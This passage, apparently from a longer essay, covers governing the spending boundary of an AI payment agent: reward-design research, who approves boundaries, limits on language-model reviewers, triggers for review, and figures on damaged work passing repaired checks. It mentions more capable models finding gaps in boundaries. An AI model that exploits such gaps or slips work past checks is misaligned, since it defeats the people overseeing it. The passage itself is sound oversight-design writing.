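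Later work reduced the burden on the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the agent ask questions to narrow down the true reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them. The account holder could likewise write one rule for utilities and another for tradespeople. The rule for tradespeople would be more likely to mention whether anyone had ordered the work.

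*RDA* (2026) scores rewards by how well the resulting behaviour matches an instruction, which is close to judging scenarios. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) keeps the idea that the agent optimises a proxy for a reward it doesn't know.

### Who should approve a boundary, and when

The person who would bear the loss should approve the scenarios and their verdicts, since they know the requirement best. An engineer should confirm that the gate gives those verdicts and that each clause of the boundary affects at least one of them. Someone who didn't write the boundary should look for gaps in it. The company selling the agent can help but shouldn't have the final say, because a looser boundary makes its product look more capable.

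A language model can safely act as an extra reviewer if it can't overrule a failed test. Similarly, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that when an action needs approval from both a fixed check and a model, adding the model can increase wrong refusals but not wrong approvals.

A fixed review date is useful, but some events should trigger a review immediately:

- an assumption alarm or a gap action
- a new tool, type of payee or payment method
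- a more capable model, which may find gaps that the old one missed
- a large increase in the number or size of payments
- any change to the boundary itself

The last is easy to neglect because a correction feels like an improvement, but in HSE's analysis, changes after commissioning were the second largest cause of incidents.

Each review also needs some new scenarios. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work passed. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs. When they tried new kinds without changing the checks, 23.3 per cent of the damaged pieces passed.
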